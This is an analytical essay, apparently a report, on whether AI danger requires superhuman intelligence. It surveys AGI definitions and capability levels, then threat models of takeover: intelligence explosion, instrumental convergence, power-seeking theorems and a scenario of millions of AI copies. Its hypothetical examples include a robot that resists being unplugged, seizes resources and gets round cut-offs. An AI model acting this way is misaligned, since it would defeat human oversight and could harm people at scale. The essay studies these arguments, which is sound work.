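# Does the danger of AI depend on its being more intelligent than humans?

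## What do "narrow", "general" and "more intelligent than humans" mean?

People disagree about which kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) are dangerous. Some fear a machine that surpasses people in every field, because it might pursue aims that nobody gave it and people might be unable to stop it. The physicist Stephen Hawking took this view in 2014, when he told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Others see the danger in systems with only a few abilities, such as image generators and early language models, and in the people who misuse them or trust them too much. *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*, an opinion piece published in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* some years before ChatGPT, argues that worry about clever machines distracts from "machines that are too dumb".

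If serious danger begins only when AI outdoes people at everything, governments can watch the few strongest models and leave the rest alone. A compute threshold would suit that approach. It is a set amount of computation used to train a model, above which extra legal duties apply. But it could miss a small model that helps somebody design a virus or fake a nude photograph of a classmate.

### The basic terms

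Narrow AI performs one kind of task, at any level of skill, so both a weak chess program and a champion one are narrow. Narrow AI includes many generative models, which learn from examples to produce new text, images, sound, video or molecular designs. It also includes most biological design tools, which learn from biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological parts.

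General AI, or AGI for "artificial general intelligence", here means AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks a person can do, at about a person's level. Other definitions vary widely, and *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) compares nine of them. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". By contrast, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig thought that the chatbots of 2023 already qualified, because they could handle so many subjects. A later proposal by Dan Hendrycks and others, described in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), takes a well-educated adult as the standard. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thinks of AGI as "a moment in time" (quoted in Scientific American, *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's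 the Finish Line?*).

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he used the word for any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains ...". This excludes a program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist, because its range is too narrow, and a machine slightly better than the average person at everything, because its advantage is too small.

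Bostrom's wording doesn't specify which humans the machine has to beat. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define superintelligence as a system that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time. They set the bar for AGI far lower, at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, though they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. So "more intelligent than humans" can mean better than an ordinary person at most things, or better than a whole research field at nearly everything. An argument that holds for the second kind of machine may not hold for the first. Genewein and colleagues think even their superintelligence would face physical and mathematical limits, and they do not assume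 that it could cure ageing or repair the climate.

### Intelligence as a sum over many tasks

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to replace such wordings with mathematics. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they start from the informal definition that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They define an agent as anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, and the agent's goal is to collect reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses the number of heads, and a correct guess earns a dollar. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess "one" every time. If they are biased, a clever agent notices and changes its guess.

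The formula adds up how well one agent does in every such environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every μ in E

- π is the agent: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or the odds of each action.
- μ is one environment, with its goal included, since the environment hands out the rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
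- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of description halves it, so that an environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 11 bits a weight of 1/2,048.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the final score.

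The measure uses weights because E is infinite, and nobody can take a plain average over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence.

If Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played perfectly, its V in the chess environment would be as high as possible. But chess takes many bits to describe, so its weight is tiny. If the description needed 1,000 bits (an invented figure), perfect chess would add at most 2^(−1000) to the score. Deep Blue would score little elsewhere because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter point out that if someone changed the rules, Kasparov would still be formidable, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had reworked it. On their measure, Deep Blue even scores lower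 than a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked well, repeats the best one nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random.

That ranking makes sense for breadth, but it would be a poor guide to danger because the formula has no term for harm. A program that could only design deadly viruses would score about as low as Deep Blue.

The measure also can't be calculated exactly, because no computer can calculate K exactly, so researchers can only approximate a real system's score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. Different weights would give different scores, though a specialist would still score badly under any weighting spread over many dissimilar tasks. Despite these objections, the formula can still be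 used loosely to describe intelligence as a continuum. Genewein and colleagues use it this way, placing AGI and superintelligence far apart on one scale with no exact threshold for either.

### Skill and breadth apart

A single score doesn't show whether a system is mediocre at everything or brilliant at one thing. Legg later worked with Morris and colleagues on a scheme that rates skill and breadth separately. Its rows grade skill against adults who have that skill, so a program's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. Its columns classify breadth as narrow or general. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The scheme's examples date from September 2023.

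| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson; the best language models at short essays and simple code | none |
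| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Imagen, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none (this cell is superintelligence) |

Chess programs are near the top of the narrow column, with Deep Blue at level 4 and the modern engine Stockfish at level 5. The chatbots of 2023 are near the bottom of the general column. The levels also make much of the confusion over the word "AGI" easier to see, because Morris and colleagues match Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition to level 1 and OpenAI's to level 4.

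Morris and colleagues found image generators harder to rate. They rated DALL-E 2, an OpenAI model that makes pictures from written descriptions, as expert because its pictures surpass what most people can draw. Yet it drew illegible lettering and hands with the wrong number of fingers. Ordinary users also struggled to word their requests well, so Morris and colleagues thought the model might be only competent in practice. The computer scientist Flora Salim noted in *What is AI superintelligence?* (2024) that this kind of generator could rank near the top or the bottom of the scale, depending on the test.

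### Jagged ability

One system can surpass people at some tasks and fall well short at others. Researchers call such a profile jagged, and in late 2026 AI systems are very capable at their strongest tasks. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread, which he had found with Claude, an AI model from the company Anthropic. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean and its library endorsed it a day later, as MoveTheNeedle.news reported in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Genewein and colleagues list further results from AI systems, including a proof on the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

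Paid office work provides a contrast. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps by taking actions as well as answering. It used 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633. Each agent received the client's brief and files. Three human evaluators then compared its work with the professional's and voted on whether a reasonable client would accept it. They agreed 94.4% of the time. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass.

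In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the tasks. Some of the failures were basic, such as empty files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The best published score is now 41.3%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

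One company's AI helped to settle a question that mathematicians had been unable to answer for 167 years, yet a model from the same company still fails on most of these freelance jobs. A score of 41.3% does not put the model below the average person, because each project compares it with a specialist in that line of work, and few people could design a building, mix a soundtrack and program a game to a professional standard. The index also leaves out teamwork and work that requires talking to the client, so even a perfect score would not show that AI could do every remote job.

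The unevenness is plainer on simpler tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that leading systems answered expert questions in science but had trouble counting the objects in a picture or recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work. Some of those gaps may have narrowed since the report came out in February 2026, given that the jump from 2.5% to 41.3% took about thirteen months.

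### Where the two-way split gives way

Systems of this kind fit neither side of the opening dispute, because they are far too broad to count as narrow and are not superintelligent. Even the scheme of Morris and colleagues lists language models twice, as competent narrow AI when they write short essays and as emerging AGI overall. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports only the first of these ratings, and says that the scheme does not count current systems as any kind of AGI.

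*AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* draws the radical conclusion that no sound line divides narrow from general AI. Much supports this conclusion. Morris and colleagues themselves leave open which tasks count towards generality and how many of them a system must master. Three years later, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a sequel from Google DeepMind, finds that existing tests still miss much of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. The range of tasks a system can do is also a matter of degree. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel grade it in several steps in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), and according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that Morris and colleagues allow only two values. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a middle column,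 "Broad", to the table.

A deeper objection is that abilities can't all be measured on one scale. *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity* takes from the philosopher Aaron Sloman the idea that intelligence has many dimensions, and that AI advances along several of them at once. If so, asking when AI will overtake people is a little like asking whether a bat has better senses than a dog. This idea has held up well, but the paper also wrongly predicted many separate machines, each with its own small job, whereas a single model now writes software, proves theorems and designs objects.

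The boundary between narrow and general AI is blurred, but Stockfish, which can only play chess, is clearly narrower than Claude. People have uneven abilities too, as Morris and colleagues remark, and we still call them generally intelligent. When a system is hard to place, this report classifies it by the part that performs the task in question.

An image tool inside a general chatbot therefore counts as narrow AI. When people used the chatbot Grok to undress real people in photographs, the harm came from image generation, and a separate image program could have done the same. The rule fits less well when one model handles both words and pictures, but still only one ability is at issue.

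GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019, also counts as narrow. It continued whatever text a user gave it. Since that text could be a translation exercise or a quiz, GPT-2 could attempt those tasks, mostly badly, and someone who cares only about range might reasonably call it a weak general system. The chatbots of 2023 and the agents of 2026 count as neither narrow AI nor superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues call such systems "general-purpose AI" because they can perform a wide variety of tasks. A system can be general-purpose at any level of skill, so the term does not mean the same thing as AGI. Whether the strongest models of late 2026 are also AGI depends on which tasks one requires an AGI to perform.

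### How large the harm, and by what route

"Dangerous" needs defining as much as "intelligent" does. Some harm falls on individuals, such as a patient who gets the wrong treatment or a pensioner who loses her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm to very large numbers of people, whether or not humanity recovers, though there is no agreed threshold for how many. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a catastrophe, but humanity could recover from it.

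People who argue about the danger of AI often have different scales of harm in mind. Someone who points to fake nude pictures and someone who says that only a superintelligence could end the human race can both be right. They disagree only if one of them thinks that a system short of superintelligence could cause a catastrophe or worse.

Harm of any size can happen in several ways. Misuse is when a person intentionally uses AI to cause harm. The important factor in misuse is uplift, which is how much the AI adds to what that person could have done with other available means. In an accident, nobody intends harm, but the system fails. For example, a diagnostic program might recommend the wrong drug for a disease it doesn't cover.

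Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Its most discussed cause is misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. The classic argument for fearing superintelligence concerns a system that has both such aims and abilities that people cannot match. In slow social change, jobs disappear, or people hand over so many judgements to AI that they lose the habit of making them, without any single moment of failure. Bengio and colleagues classify both loss of control and ordinary unreliability as "malfunctions". It is better to separate them here because a very simple program can be unreliable, while people disagree about how capable a system must be before humans could lose control of it.

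Morris and colleagues linked the routes to their levels. They expected most risk from narrow systems, and from general systems below expert AGI, to stem from human actions. They expected mass job losses at expert AGI, and thought existential dangers most likely to emerge at the top two levels of general AI. This judgement, which was not based on an experiment, supports the view that the gravest danger will arise only when machines are more intelligent than humans.

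Greater ability makes it possible to let an AI system act alone, but people decide whether to allow that, and they can give a weak system too much freedom. The order in which a system gains its skills may also matter. A system that masters chemical engineering before it reasons well about ethics could be dangerous long before it is good at everything.

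## Why would an AI that surpasses people in every field be dangerous?

In 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, told an audience in Manchester that thinking machines would soon surpass human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) explains the worry behind this: intelligence gives people power over other species, so anyone who builds something more intelligent than people has to find a way to keep power over it.

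The bleakest version of the argument comes from two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*. The publication Lawfare quotes their central claim: if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, set out MIRI's case more briefly. Together with the older literature, it comes to five premises:

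1. People can build AI that surpasses them in every field, or can build AI that will build it.
2. Such a system will pursue some goal persistently and work its way round obstacles.
3. Intelligence alone will not give the system good goals, and its makers don't know how to do so reliably.
4. Almost any goal will give the system a reason to keep running and to gather resources.
5. If people try to stop the system, it will win.

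Being more capable than humans matters most for whether AI can take over its own development and whether it would win a conflict with them. The premises about goals could also be true of a much weaker system.

### Can anybody build it?

The statistician I. J. Good described one route in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design a better one still, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

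His definition requires a machine to surpass people at everything, but this step only requires it to surpass them at designing machines. A system that was better than people at AI research but bad at poetry could start the same process.

*Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction, gives an example with invented figures. An AI makes its first breakthrough in AI research after nine days, and each breakthrough shortens the wait for the next by about a tenth. The waits are 9 days, 8.1 days, 7.3 days and so on, and they add up to no more than 90 days (9 ÷ 0.1) however many there are. An AI that started on 1 January would reach the physical limits of computing, whatever those are, by the end of March.

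This works only if breakthroughs don't get much harder. If each one takes a ninth more work than the last, the extra work cancels out the extra speed (0.9 × 10/9 = 1), and the wait between breakthroughs stays at nine days. If the work grows faster than that, progress slows.

The philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* gives similar reasons to doubt the explosion. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A single slow step, such as a long experiment, can hold up everything else. Hardware has physical limits, and enormous growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in skill, for example at chess. Defenders of the explosion have no measurement that settles the question. Yudkowsky himself described the returns on reinvested intelligence as an open problem in an earlier paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

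The rest of the argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. In their review of the literature, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini treat rapid progress and power-seeking as two separate arguments. AI could still surpass people gradually, say over thirty years, but people would then have much longer to test and correct it, and rival systems would be more likely to keep pace with it.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, denies that superintelligence is on its way. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) wrote on 10 September that nobody knows how to create such a machine, or whether one is possible. He thinks that many key inventions are missing and that larger language models won't supply them. He regards self-improvement as a trope that futurists have repeated since Good's paper.

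The progress of 2026 counts against much of this. Claude, a language model of the kind Newport had in mind, helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis ten weeks after his essay. AI agents also complete far more of the Remote Labor Index than they did a year ago. Neither result amounts to superintelligence, and mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. Newport is also right that nobody has published a design for a superintelligence.

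But nobody had a design for the abilities of today's AI either. Engineers train AI models on vast amounts of data and then find out what they can do, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted". I. J. Good expected that building an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, but AI companies have made great progress without it.

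Even people who worry about superintelligence have underestimated deep learning. In 2022 Russell called the language models of the day, which were built with it, brittle and often parrot-like, and expected the field to move away from relying on it within a decade. So far it has not. Forecasts of faster progress are no more certain. MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be only moderately surprised if it took two decades. On whether such a machine is possible at all, Russell asks what evidence could ever show that no arrangement of atoms can outperform the human brain.

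### Would a more intelligent machine have better goals?

An AI that can outwit everybody might not be wise enough to avoid harming them. The usual reason given is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) formulated in *The Superintelligent Will*. According to the thesis, intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A system could have a great deal of this skill and use it only to calculate the digits of pi.

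Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long. He also avoids the question of whether morality is objective. Even if a fully rational being would have to care about moral facts, a machine could be very good at planning but lack whatever else full rationality requires.

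Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a magazine article based on his book *Human Compatible*, points out that a self-driving car accepts any address as its destination. Making it a better driver won't cause it to refuse addresses divisible by 17.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the trouble it was causing people. Russell agrees that it might, but its objective would still give that trouble no weight if the people who wrote the objective had left it out. Brooks's point has some force against stories in which a machine misreads a simple request, since a superintelligence would know what its makers had meant, but it could know what people want without having that as a goal.

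The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. Even if such agents can exist, we don't know from this which goals developers will produce. Developers don't pick goals at random, and they train today's models on human writing and human feedback, which could well push the models' goals towards human ones.

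So the argument needs a further reason to expect bad goals. Russell argues that people can't write down everything they care about. He compares an AI built to pursue a fixed objective to a genie in a story where people always use their third wish to undo the first two. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training doesn't let engineers choose a system's goals directly. According to Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, many AI researchers accept that superintelligence would be powerful but think they can learn to give it good goals.

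A machine doesn't have to be more intelligent than people to cause this kind of harm. In Russell's view, social media algorithms, which are narrow systems, have already learned to get more clicks by manipulating what users want, and have damaged democracy in the process. But a more capable system can do more harm if its goal is wrong, and people will find the mistake harder to notice if they can no longer follow what the system is doing.

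### Why many goals favour the same means

A system might do harm in pursuing a harmless goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals, acquire resources and improve themselves. He called these tendencies drives because they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, illustrates them with a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players:

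- If somebody unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so it has a reason to prevent this. Nothing in its goal counts against killing the person who reaches for the plug.
- If somebody tries to make it play draughts as well, it will play less chess, so it has a reason to resist the change.
- More computing power and money would improve its play, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.
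- Better search algorithms would win more games, so it has a reason to redesign itself.

Bostrom calls the general idea instrumental convergence. Some means are useful for so many ends that agents with very different goals are likely to adopt them. He lists five such means: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People don't have a drive to fill in their tax returns, but most do so because failing to would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

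Even a modest goal may not limit how many resources an AI uses. Bostrom imagines an AI that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using more resources to check that there are 32. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the AI loses nothing by checking and has no better use for the resources, it never has a reason to stop.

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun think that this worry projects human psychology onto machines. LeCun says that AI will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell replies that nobody has to build one in, because almost any objective is hard for a machine to achieve once it has been switched off, so staying in operation becomes a subgoal of whatever objective it has.

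Russell's reply works for a system that plans ahead about the real world and whose goal extends into the future, but not for every program with a goal. Stockfish tries to win at chess, yet it never defends its power supply, because its calculations cover only the positions on the board. Omohundro's robot differs because it can plan about more than the board. *The Problem with Advanced AI* (2025) similarly argues that pursuing a goal is not enough to make something superintelligent, since Stockfish would then already be a superintelligence.

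Surpassing people is therefore only a secondary part of this argument. Bostrom expects a more intelligent agent to be more likely to notice which steps would help it reach its goals. He also lists cases where the pattern weakens. An agent that can copy itself may not care about any one copy, and an agent whose rivals are equally strong may find that gathering more resources isn't worth the effort.

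### A small mathematical example

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities that an action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much expected reward as possible. They asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

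Imagine a robot at a fork. The left path leads to a single end state, "off", which the robot can never leave. The right path leads to a room with three doors, each leading to a different end state. The robot's only goal is to maximize its average reward in the long run, so only its end state matters.

If the four end states are given the values 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 at random, there are 24 equally likely ways to assign them. In 6 of these, "off" gets the 0.9 and the robot should go left. In the other 18, or three-quarters of them, the 0.9 is behind one of the doors and the robot should go right. Other numbers would give the same result, as long as every end state is equally likely to get the highest one. With 999 end states on the right and one on the left, going right would be best 999 times in 1,000.

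The robot avoids "off" three times in four, even though it has no wish to survive, because "off" is only one of four outcomes and usually isn't the best one.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- s is the state that the agent is in, and R(s) is the reward there. The formula subtracts it because the agent has no control over where it already is.
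- V\*(s, γ) is the most reward that the agent can expect from that state onwards, under one particular reward function.
- γ, the Greek letter gamma, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward that comes one step later counts γ times as much.
- E is the average over all the reward functions under consideration.
- (1 − γ) / γ rescales the total, which would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

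If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2, the average of a single random draw. The room with three doors has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. So the right-hand path leads to more power and is also the better choice for most reward functions.

The general proof relies on swapping values between states. Suppose the outcomes one choice can lead to include a copy of the outcomes another can lead to. Whenever a reward function favours the smaller set, a swap turns it into one that favours the larger set, so at least as many reward functions favour the larger set. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game *Pac-Man*. A player caught by a ghost is stuck on the final screen, while one who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including many unrelated to the game's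 real score.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the agent acts optimally, which trained systems rarely do in complicated settings, and that the world is finite and fully visible to the agent. Counting reward functions also gives every reshuffling of the reward values equal weight, but developers choose rewards on purpose and could reward a robot for switching off when told to. Turner and colleagues accept this but think it may be hard to find rewards that create no bad incentives.

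More power is not always the better choice, either. In one of their examples, one path leaves three end states open and another leaves only two of those three, but the second path is best two times in three because the first is usually a detour. Their theory also doesn't explain when an agent that seeks power in this sense would take power away from others. They say they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power.

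The later paper *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxes the most demanding assumption, that the agent is optimal. The result holds if changing some setting, such as the goal, can redirect the agent from one outcome to another. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies this to trained systems, but only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on".

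That is a demanding condition, because training keeps behaviour that scores well, and a system can score well in training without pursuing the score, or any other single goal, in new situations. Only experiments on trained models can show what they do. The theorem also does not compare the agent with a human, so it does not support the idea that danger begins at the human level.

### Would it win?

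A machine with a bad goal and a reason to resist is not much of a threat if people can switch it off. The argument that they couldn't rests mainly on the machine's superiority over humans. Russell argues that a superintelligence would already have thought of the off switch and taken steps to prevent its use. Saying that we can always turn it off is like saying that we can beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by putting our stones in the right places.

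Such a system might gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. A weapon that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that now. Domination can also be harder than destruction, since the winner has to withstand every later attack.

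The United States may have come close to such an advantage when it alone had atomic bombs, but it did not use them to conquer the world. Bostrom thinks that an AI might show less restraint. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* explains his view that people are reluctant to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. An AI that could achieve its goal in proportion to its resources would take the bet if the odds were even slightly in its favor.

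The best-known support for this premise is a comparison with gorillas. In *Human Compatible*, Russell points out that the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human line about ten million years ago, and asks how the gorillas feel about that now. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that our fate could come to depend on a machine, just as the gorillas' fate depends more on people than on gorillas. He notes that, unlike the gorillas, we have the advantage of making the first move. Yudkowsky and Soares think a conflict with such an AI would be as one-sided as a chess game between the best human player and a modern program.

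The writer David Chapman disputes the comparison in his book *Better without AI*. He says humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Their power began to grow quickly only in the last few thousand years, apparently because they had accumulated knowledge and tools, and the Industrial Revolution was almost certainly not due to a rise in innate intelligence. If so, a more intelligent machine would not automatically be more powerful.

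The usual reply is that an AI would not have to start from nothing. *Superintelligence FAQ* concedes that lions would tear apart a lone human without tools, but a superintelligence would have all of human civilisation to work with. It could learn from our books, use our computer networks and persuade people to act for it. Chimpanzees also live near human knowledge but can do very little with it, so intelligence must matter to some extent. Chapman's history still weakens the gorilla comparison, because it suggests that new power comes partly from building things and trying them out, and nobody knows how far better thinking could speed that up.

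In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that modern people can do much more than ancient people because they have better knowledge and technology, and that AI adds to that technology. People can also decide how much power an AI system has by restricting its permissions, monitoring it, and building in automatic cut-offs, much as they do with other risky technology.

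Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that no cut-off is safe from an AI that understands the cut-off better than its designers do. An AI that excelled at hacking or persuasion might also obtain permissions that nobody meant to give it. This answer assumes that the AI is far more capable than everyone defending against it, including defenders with strong AI of their own. If its advantage is small, the precautions Narayanan and Kapoor recommend could work, but they could also fail against a weaker system if companies gave it wide powers to save money.

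In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, the neuroscientist Blake Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other researchers doubt that intelligence decides which species survive. They point to the Late Devonian period, when the spread of plants is thought to have changed the atmosphere and helped to wipe out three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants. This is a good reply to the claim that the more intelligent species always wins, but it is not very reassuring, because it means that something much less intelligent than its victims can destroy them.

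Richards and colleagues also argue that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and cables. A superintelligence would therefore try to keep people alive. To do without them, it would need automated mines, power stations, chip factories and shipping. Building all that would take a long time, and people could notice the danger and step in at each stage. An AI in control of weapons of mass destruction could kill a great many people sooner, but humans would first have to give it that control.

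These physical limits make a sudden takeover less likely, but they are weaker as a permanent defence. Richards and colleagues accept that if the whole economy were automated, a superintelligence might decide that people were unnecessary. Companies have commercial reasons to automate each stage, and a system that could plan ahead might cooperate until it no longer needed anybody. It might also persuade people to build what it lacked. Richards and colleagues suggest countering such manipulation as we now counter online fraud, by training people and developing software to detect it. This might work against a system somewhat better than a human swindler, but it is much less certain to work against one that far surpasses everybody.

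The disagreement is therefore partly about quantities. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* makes the outcome depend on how much more intelligent the AI is than others, how far its goals differ from ours, and how easily it could cause destruction. It finds each premise substantially probable and the conclusion too likely to ignore. This claim is far weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty, and the evidence supports it better. Nobody has observed a contest between people and a superintelligence, and comparisons with gorillas or chess can't show how long people could hold out while they still control infrastructure such as power stations.

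An AI also would not have to surpass people in every field to win. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than we do, but that this has not helped them. He agrees that intelligence has many dimensions, and so expects no single moment at which AI "exceeds human intelligence". A system could be worse than people at cooking and comedy and still be dangerous if it was far better at planning, persuasion, engineering and breaking into computers.

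## Could AI take control without being smarter than people?

An AI no more capable than a skilled office worker would still have some advantages over that worker. It could run as many copies of itself as the available computers allowed, work day and night, and pass on what one copy had learned to the rest. People might also give it control of company accounts, power stations or weapons because it did the work cheaply. Several researchers think that advantages like these could make up for not being smarter than people.

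### A very large workforce

Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI could take control without being smarter than people, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines an AI system that can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer, but nothing more. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trained the first one could use the same computers to run a vast number of copies.

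His figures, which he adapted from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, count the basic arithmetical operations that a computer carries out:

- Training the system takes about 10^30 operations in total.
- Running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second.
- The computation used for training could therefore run copies for 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.
- A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to roughly 317 million years of work.

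That is enough to run 317 million copies for a year. Karnofsky puts this at over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Because the copies would not sleep, they would work as many hours as 1.3 billion people working 40 hours a week.

How many copies could run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the same computers could run 317 million copies. If it took three months, the computers would have to be four times as fast, and they could run nearly 1.3 billion. The number also depends on how much computing power each copy needs. Cotra's central estimate is about ten times higher than the figure Karnofsky uses, and that change alone would cut the 317 million to 32 million. But her central estimate for training is also higher, and Karnofsky says that using all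 her central figures would increase the total. The calculation is only a rough guide to the scale, and it leaves out the memory each copy needs, but even 32 million copies would outnumber the staff of any company.

The Remote Labor Index shows that no AI can yet do everything a remote worker can. Karnofsky expects that if one could, copies of it would earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each computer. Together, the copies might gain the kind of decisive advantage that Bostrom imagined for a single superintelligence.

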